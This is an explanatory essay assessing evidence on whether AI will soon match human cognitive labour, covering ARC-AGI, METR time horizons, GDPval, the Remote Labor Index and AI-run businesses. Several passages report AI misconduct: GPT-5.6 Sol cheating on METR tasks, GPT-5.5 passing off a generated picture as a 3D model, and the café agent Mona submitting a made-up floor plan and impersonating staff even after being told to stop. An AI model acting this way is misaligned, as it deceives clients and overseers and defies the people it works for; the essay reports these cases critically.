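A firm could work around the amnesia by having the system keep notes or by giving it the client's whole file each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. An employer wouldn't care whether the memory was in the model or in a separate file, as long as the work was right. The force of the objection therefore depends on how long the workarounds keep working, which Astra's success with compaction in short games doesn't show.

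Even a perfect score would not establish that AI will soon match or exceed human cognitive labour. Hendrycks and colleagues say their test measures the abilities of an educated adult, leaves out specialised know-how, and doesn't predict automation. A well-educated adult without actuarial training can't value a pension fund. A model could also lose points for failing to tap back a rhythm and still be an excellent actuary.

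Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), gives no total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two more, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the eight at once. Testers would give the system private tasks for each faculty, and an independent body would audit the tasks and results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it beats.

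This makes the human comparison much clearer than "a well-educated adult" does, or than ARC Prize's median, which leaves out everyone who failed the level. It is also a demanding standard. If the ten faculties were statistically independent, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but many competent employees would still fall short on at least one faculty, and a competent machine could too. However, beating the median adult at problem solving doesn't qualify a machine for work that employers give only to specialists.

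Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems. They say that learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests, and that many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. They also insist that companies should try a system on their actual work before relying on it.

### Exams that fall, and exams with mistakes in them

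Difficult exams have not stayed hard for AI models for long either. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to an OpenAI figure cited by the AGI Society. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

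The two scores come from different versions of the exam. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers and released a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the exam. But these errors can't account for most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same error rate as the whole exam, and the best model of 2025 had been right on every faulty problem, it would still have scored under 50%.

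Programming tests have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real faults in open-source software to repair and checks the repairs with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set, and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark.

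The audit also found contamination, meaning that a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Faulty marking lowers scores and contamination raises them, but the errors don't cancel out, because a programmer who fixes a bug in her own way can fail a badly written test, while a model that remembers the original fix will pass it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

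Keeping the problems secret doesn't fully prevent this. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its earlier puzzles, it gave the model grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC. But in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize inferred that the model had seen a lot of ARC material. A laboratory can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers by computer and train a model on the successful reasoning, until a private puzzle closely resembles one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, so it made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different in kind from the public ones.

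### Whether the fallen benchmarks add up

Sceptics can fairly say that each benchmark that AI has beaten has shown less than people expected. This is partly because of how people design benchmarks. ARC Prize says that it targets the "residual gap" between AI and people, so it looks for tasks that models currently fail. Such a benchmark starts near zero by design, so a low first score is weak evidence of how far behind models are in general. When the score rises, it shows that models have closed one gap that the designers selected.

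AI's high scores on many different benchmarks at about the same time are weaker evidence than is usually claimed, because the results probably share a cause and so add little to one another. ARC Prize's own paper suggests one, arguing that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a computer can tell them exactly when they are right. Nearly every benchmark allows that kind of checking, because its answers have to be marked. Benchmarks as a group therefore over-represent the cognitive labour AI should do best, and under-represent work such as advising a client whether to sue, where it may take years to find out whether the advice was right, if anyone ever does.

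Some benchmarks also remain unsolved. According to figures the AGI Society collected from OpenAI, Astra scored 57.2% even with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

A better argument for the reply is how quickly the gaps now close. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first ARC-AGI puzzles and about one year on the second set. On the third, scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% on the plain harness in under six months. Laboratories give these puzzles far more attention than they did in 2019, which probably explains some of the acceleration. But progress was fastest on ARC-AGI-3, which had the strongest protection against practice.

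While scores were still below 1%, Chollet also said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a sceptic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended watching the ARC leaderboards above every other measure, but cautioned that failing the puzzles rules out AGI while solving them doesn't prove it. By that standard, Astra's result removes one of the best arguments against the claim that AI will soon match or exceed human cognitive labour, which is that models can't learn anything they haven't practised. The result is weaker as evidence for the claim.

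## The length of tasks AI can complete, and what the trend implies

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to when AI might be able to do a job, because they can't rise above 100% and a point on one exam has no fixed relation to a point on another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length has no upper limit, so the trend can be extended to estimate when AI might complete tasks of a given length.

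### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timing. An AI model with suitable tools then tries each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.

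METR fits a separate logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. The curve relates success to the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task. METR chooses h and β so that the curve fits the model's record as closely as possible. A task of length h has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p,

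horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon, h, of 11 hours 59 minutes and a β of about 0.6. The second formula then gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth as long.

A 12-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

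### From minutes to more than a working day

The figures in this table up to Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which enlarged the task set to 228.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
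| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because its tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date and the set of tasks. In January 2026 METR estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the older, smaller set of tasks, the estimate since 2024 was 109 days. Most people now quote either seven months for the long-run trend or four months for the recent one.

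In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of the 2023 and 2024 models look greater than it was. It doesn't explain the rise from 1 hour to 12 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, a doubling about every three months.

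In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the software had penalised steep curves. The resulting flatter curves fell more slowly at the longest task lengths, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to little more than a month's progress if horizons double every four months.

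Even after the correction, doing better on short tasks can, oddly, lower a model's 50% horizon. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12, though its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its few failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, which raises its estimated success rate on long tasks.

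### Extending the line to a working month

A full-time employee who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. If the horizon starts at h hours and doubles every D months, it reaches 167 hours after

D × log₂(167 ÷ h) months.

The 50% row below starts from Opus 4.6, and the 80% row from Mythos Preview, which has a horizon of 4 hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

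| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| 4 hours at 80%, March 2026 | 22 months (January 2028) | 38 months (May 2029) |

Starting the 80% row at 3.1 hours would give 23 and 40 months, so a small error in the starting point matters much less than the choice of doubling time. But the error may be large. Across the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, the wait for a 50% horizon at the four-month rate falls from 20 months to 5.

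The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Laboratories have lately put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever worked. The amount used for this can grow very fast only while it is a small share of the total. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found no sign of anything that would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

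The 80% row holds only if the horizon at 80% success grows as fast as the one at 50%. METR has found the two trends very similar so far. Both rows also depend on month-long tasks being harder than day-long tasks only in the way that day-long tasks are harder than hour-long ones. METR's data for these models can't test this, because the longest task took less than 30 hours. A month-long project may require abilities that hardly matter in a day-long one, such as noticing in the third week that the original plan was wrong.

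### What the horizon leaves out

Long tasks are scarce even within the measured range. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Its own analysis suggests that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, and correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. A few tasks can also change the result substantially. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it did very well on a few public tasks in machine-learning research. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar criticism of the original set, which had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell.

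Errors of this size would shift the dates by a few months, but the choice of human comparison could shift them by more. The people METR times are new to the code they work on, whereas an employer would normally give the job to someone who knows it. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, suggests that someone familiar with the code might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. If so, a month of an experienced employee's work corresponds to about 1,670 hours on METR's scale. Reaching that length would take another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

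The tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Laboratories have concentrated on this kind of work because automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy and programmers are expensive. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in a field were a hundredth as long as in software, and both doubled every four months, that field would reach any given horizon 27 months after software.

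Work that depends on judgement may not follow the software trend at all. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people assess the whole result instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a 46% success rate in October on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, far below what a 12-hour horizon would suggest. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them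 useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model with a 50% success rate may still be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group, and only if someone can tell which attempt worked. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always got right could safely hand those over, but would still need a person for the ones it never solved. The employer would need fewer people for the same work, but couldn't replace any one job completely.

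### Three readings for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible figures, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because the exclusions left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

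If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI will reach tasks that take a working month in about 16 months starting from 11.3 hours, or in 5 months starting from 71 hours. If the horizon is 270 hours, the model has already passed that point. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The 11.3-hour estimate is the most relevant to a claim about labour because it counts cheating as failure, and an employer doesn't want work that only appears to be finished. It may still understate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

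### Whether the graph should move anyone

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify how heavily people rely on it. He has also said that the graph should not change anyone's estimate at all, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1. METR's researchers accept part of the criticism. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, but stood by the core results.

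But a ratio of exactly 1 is hard to defend, because Witkin would also have to say that if horizons had stayed at four minutes since 2023, this would have been no evidence against AI soon doing cognitive labour. Most sceptics would surely have cited it as evidence. Errors in timing also can't explain the whole rise, because METR's figures grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and a wrongly timed task affects both models' curves.

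The trend has also done reasonably well as a forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, used it to predict a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). This shows that METR's series is fairly predictable, and that people who trusted it were more likely to be too cautious than too bold, but not that it measures labour in general. A reply to Witkin on Transformer, which also published his essay, argues that critics who expected the trend to be confined to software were probably wrong, given METR's results in other fields, and that critics should write down how far they expect the trend to carry over.

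Witkin has a stronger case if he means that the graph is weak evidence. Laboratories would have trained their models heavily on software whether or not the same methods could do an accountant's job, so AI was fairly likely to become able to complete long software tasks either way. Suppose growth this fast had a 90% chance if AI will soon match human cognitive labour and a 60% chance if it won't. The graph would then raise a 20% estimate that AI will soon do so to only 27%, while a flat line would have lowered it to about 6%.

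### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tracks progress over a wider range of abilities than METR does. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks using a method like the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and finds the values that best explain all the scores together:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

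Doing well on a hard benchmark raises a model's score on Epoch's index much more than doing well on an easy one. The index can compare models that haven't taken the same tests, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as old ones become saturated. But a point on the index has no natural meaning, unlike an hour, and the apparent gap between two models depends partly on the shape of the curve Epoch chose.

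The index shows an acceleration at about the same time as METR's graph. According to Wiblin, progress was roughly steady from 2022 to 2024, then became two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch's own *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a smaller increase, about 90% after April 2024. Naam notes that among models METR has measured, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling roughly every four months, in line with METR's rate. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are far from independent, because they cover many of the same models and both rely heavily on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

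Some people use the index to estimate horizons that METR's tasks are too short to measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate converts index points to hours, which assumes that the relation between the two holds beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

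Whether progress accelerated again in 2026 is less clear. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. According to Infobae, METR found that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that progress before then might have been unusually slow.

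OpenAI's internal version of the index shows no comparable jump. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch's 14, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the leaders. If he is right, Anthropic's figures are weak evidence that the industry's doubling time is shorter than four months.

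## Samples of paid work and trials of running a business

Some researchers test AI on the kind of work that clients and employers pay for, and have professionals judge the results. Others have put AI in charge of a business. Both approaches test the claim about cognitive labour more directly than puzzles or exams do.

### Two samples of paid work

OpenAI built GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover a wide range of office work. It includes 44 occupations with high total pay, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). At least 60% of the tasks in each occupation are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators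 has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

An expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

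*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

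Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise comes from a better harness. Brand and Burnham point out that models in the early runs had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work. But Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with the same setup and a smaller budget, so much of the improvement probably comes from the model itself.

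### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| What the judges decide | Which piece of work is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work as equal to the freelancer's |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
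| Best score, mid-2026 | over 95%, with AI judges | 15.8% |

The evidence is mixed on whether task length explains the gap. Models win less often on GDPval as tasks get longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as the freelancer's working time rises. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law that take only about two hours. The best model scored 30% on it in February 2026, partly because its designers made the tasks hard for AI and mixed the relevant files with irrelevant ones.

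File formats probably matter more. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that is hard to judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming, because its evaluators view everything that way. As a result, the sample leans heavily towards multimedia. To check an animation or a 3D model, an AI has to open it in the right program and look at it closely, which current models do badly. In the first round, 17.6% of the AI deliverables had corrupt or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. One video ran for eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client wanted. The index is therefore poor evidence of how well AI can do accounting, as GDPval is for video editing.

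The two standards of judgement also differ, though this probably explains less of the gap. A GDPval judge only has to prefer one piece of work to the alternative, so a losing piece may still be usable, and a winning one may contain a mistake that a client would reject. When other experts looked again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its results bad or catastrophic, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

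Both benchmarks supply all the information the AI needs, which makes the work easier than it would be in most offices. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Neither benchmark includes work that depends on talking to other people, so even a perfect score on both would not show that an AI could do a project manager's job.

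The most striking GDPval result needs particular caution because it comes from AI judges. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 they preferred the human's work to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator, a deception that a judge would miss if it never opened the 3D model. Documents are easier for an AI to judge, so the GDPval figure may be less inflated, but it isn't comparable with the 74% from human experts.

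### What a win is worth to an employer

GPT-5 produced a GDPval deliverable in under five minutes, about 90 times faster than a professional. The saving shrinks once someone has to check the result and redo the task if it isn't good enough. If the AI's work is good enough with probability w, then

expected time = AI time + checking time + (1 − w) × human time.

Patwardhan and colleagues put the human time at 404 minutes and the checking time at 109. With GPT-5's w of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. If w rose to 74%, the saving would be 46%. Even an AI that never failed would save only 72% if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each piece. This calculation slightly understates the saving from using AI, because employers check people's work too and the formula doesn't count that time.

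Fable 5's record on freelance projects is also less impressive after accounting for cost. It had a budget of $150 per project and a 15.8% success rate, so an accepted project could cost up to $950, including failed attempts. The freelancers' projects cost $633 on average.

### Finishing a job and nearly finishing it

AI agents score much higher on Agents' Last Exam when they get partial credit. Its 122 public tasks include laying out a circuit board and calculating legal fees from a billing register, and a program marks the results against hidden answers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with an average score of 77.4%, but it fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. Astra averaged 73.1% and completed 42.6%. GPT-5.5 led an earlier round with an average of 42.8% and a completion rate of 24.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents'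 Last Exam with 24.0%*. The organisers replace some tasks about every six months, so the two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

AI models also leave many jobs unfinished in other tests of long work. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows in which the AI operates a computer, and in the best result that Snorkel AI lists, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 44.3% of them. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests how well AI agents automate workflows. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, has added a version of AutomationBench with private tasks to its main index. On AA-Briefcase, whose tasks represent a month of work in fields such as product management, Fable 5 completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time, according to Wiblin.

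Incomplete or flawed work is more useful when people can easily see what is missing or wrong. A report without its last chapter is still very useful because a person can write the chapter, but a set of accounts with an error somewhere may be of little use, because finding the error can take as long as redoing the accounts.

Small failure rates also compound over a long job. Suppose a job has twenty steps that must all succeed. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the AI will finish the job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. To finish 95% of such jobs, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% per step. A modest improvement per step can therefore turn an agent that fails most long jobs into one that finishes most of them. Wiblin thinks this happened to programming agents at the end of 2025.

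The calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, which they often aren't. Suppose each step fails 5% of the time, but a check catches 80% of the failures and the AI then gets one more try, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step now succeeds 98.8% of the time, and all twenty succeed 79% of the time instead of 36%. The Center for AI Safety found that a separate critic improved the work on freelance projects. But a second try doesn't help if the AI can't do the step at all or the critic misses the same mistakes the AI does. It may also come too late if the mistake was to send a payment or mislead an official.

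The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If an AI failed every step in 5% of jobs and none in the rest, it would still succeed at 95% of steps, but it would finish 95% of jobs. Results from the Remote Labor Index suggest that failures cluster in particular kinds of work. If every hour of a freelancer's work carried the same independent risk of failure, a model that completed 16% of projects of one length would complete under 3% of projects twice as long, but the results show no such fall.

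### AI in charge of a business

Someone running a business has to decide what to work on as well as do the work. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy is to bargain suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and sell only high-margin items, but the models rarely stop to look for it. Some newer models earned less because their makers had trained them to avoid ruthless tactics, so a lower balance doesn't always mean less ability.

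The AI Village gives models real projects, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Over one to two years they raised $2,000, attracted 23 people to a gathering in a San Francisco park and sold $200 worth of merchandise. Early models lost track of their tasks and needed people to intervene. Later ones kept track much better but spent too much of their time planning rather than carrying out the plans.

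Andon Labs went furthest by opening a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco and leaving almost all the management, including licences, hiring and supplies, to AI. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also submitted a made-up floor plan when applying to the police for outdoor seating, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. After being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

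The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three, mostly because of rent. The shop's manager, Luna, which runs on Claude, handled daily operations fairly well but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy. These figures date from early July 2026, before the release of Opus 5 and Astra.

The losses are weak evidence about AI's abilities, because many new cafés run by people also lose money and no person ran the same café for comparison. Wiblin says he would take a profit as a strong sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. But customers might come because an AI runs the place, so a profit would be more convincing if it lasted after the novelty wore off. Mona's conduct is better evidence than the café's accounts, since an employer would probably dismiss a manager who impersonated a colleague twice. Even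 so, most office workers don't run businesses, and AI could become able to do most of their jobs and still fail at running a café.

### Skills that people learn at work

Mona had to find out for itself what the café could cook, whereas a GDPval task would have included that information. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks people are valuable at work largely because they can pick up this kind of local knowledge. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it.

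Patel thinks this reply misses the point. A model would have to learn how macrophages look on slides prepared in that laboratory, and then the biologist would need another model for the next small task. He argues that people are valuable because employers don't have to build "schleppy training loops for every small part of their job". A person can learn from a few corrections and apply the lesson elsewhere. Patel also points out that AI companies pay for special training in web browsers and Excel, which would make little sense if their models were about to learn such things on the job. He accepts that it's efficient to teach common tools once, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

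Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that in-context learning might be enough, where a model uses information in the text it is working from without being changed itself. With enough varied training, an agent might enter an unfamiliar workplace, keep notes and work out what to do as it went. The biologist could show the agent some labelled slides and correct its mistakes, and the agent could consult those corrections the next day.

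Kokotajlo also replies that many copies of an AI could learn together. Even if AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, tens of thousands of copies could gather that experience at once, build training exercises and share the result. He concedes that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Local skills pose a similar problem, because copies in many laboratories could learn to recognise macrophages in general, but only the copy in this laboratory would see how its staff prepare their slides. Pooling would help more if it taught the copies how to learn a new laboratory's habits quickly.

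Programming is the best evidence so far that workarounds can do much to make up for AI's lack of continual learning. Agents became useful for substantial projects at the end of 2025, although Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning itself. But a programmer's local knowledge is unusually accessible to AI, since much of it is in the code and the agent can run the program to see whether a change works. In many other jobs, the equivalent knowledge is in colleagues' heads.

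Researchers could test Patel's claim by giving a model the laboratory's written procedures and a few dozen labelled slides. For a month, they would compare its verdicts with the biologist's and give it the same corrections a new assistant would get. If it matched a new assistant, and still did after the laboratory changed its stain, in-context learning would be enough for that task.

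## Robotics benchmarks

Cognitive labour needs only a computer, but some people want to see robots do household chores before they accept that AI will soon match humans at it. They usually think that learning to work in a new kitchen and learning a new job draw on the same ability. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven achievements that they thought would be trivial for an AGI, including washing dishes. One of the two men wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" by anyone who thought AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes.

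### Whether the learner or the hardware is missing

Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen requires recognising an unfamiliar machine, guessing which cupboard holds the cups and trying something else when the first button does nothing. Almost any adult can do this without practice. A robot that could do it would show perception, planning and fast learning in one task.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel says that people need very little training to do useful work with existing robots by remote control. The operator and the software use the same arms and grippers, so he concludes that robots lack the ability to learn as people do, which is also what AI lacks in office work. If robots had it, companies wouldn't have to visit a thousand homes to teach them to pick up dishes. He gives no data, but the idea is easy to test. If remote operators can do 90% of a set of chores with a given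 robot and its own software can do 50%, the hardware doesn't explain the difference.

Hardware limits prevent robots from doing some chores. In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. A person controlling the robot remotely would have failed too. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are far less advanced than cameras, as well as more expensive and more delicate. Safety is another obstacle, since a robot that works well in an empty kitchen may still be too dangerous to use near a toddler.

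Few of these problems affect desk work. A robot can't undo breaking a glass, whereas an AI that writes a bad draft can delete it and start again. One reply to Barnett and Besiroglu was that an AGI might become dictator of every country and still be unable to wash dishes.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that our senses and movements evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because we haven't mastered it. If he was right, we should expect AI to match office workers well before it matches cleaners.

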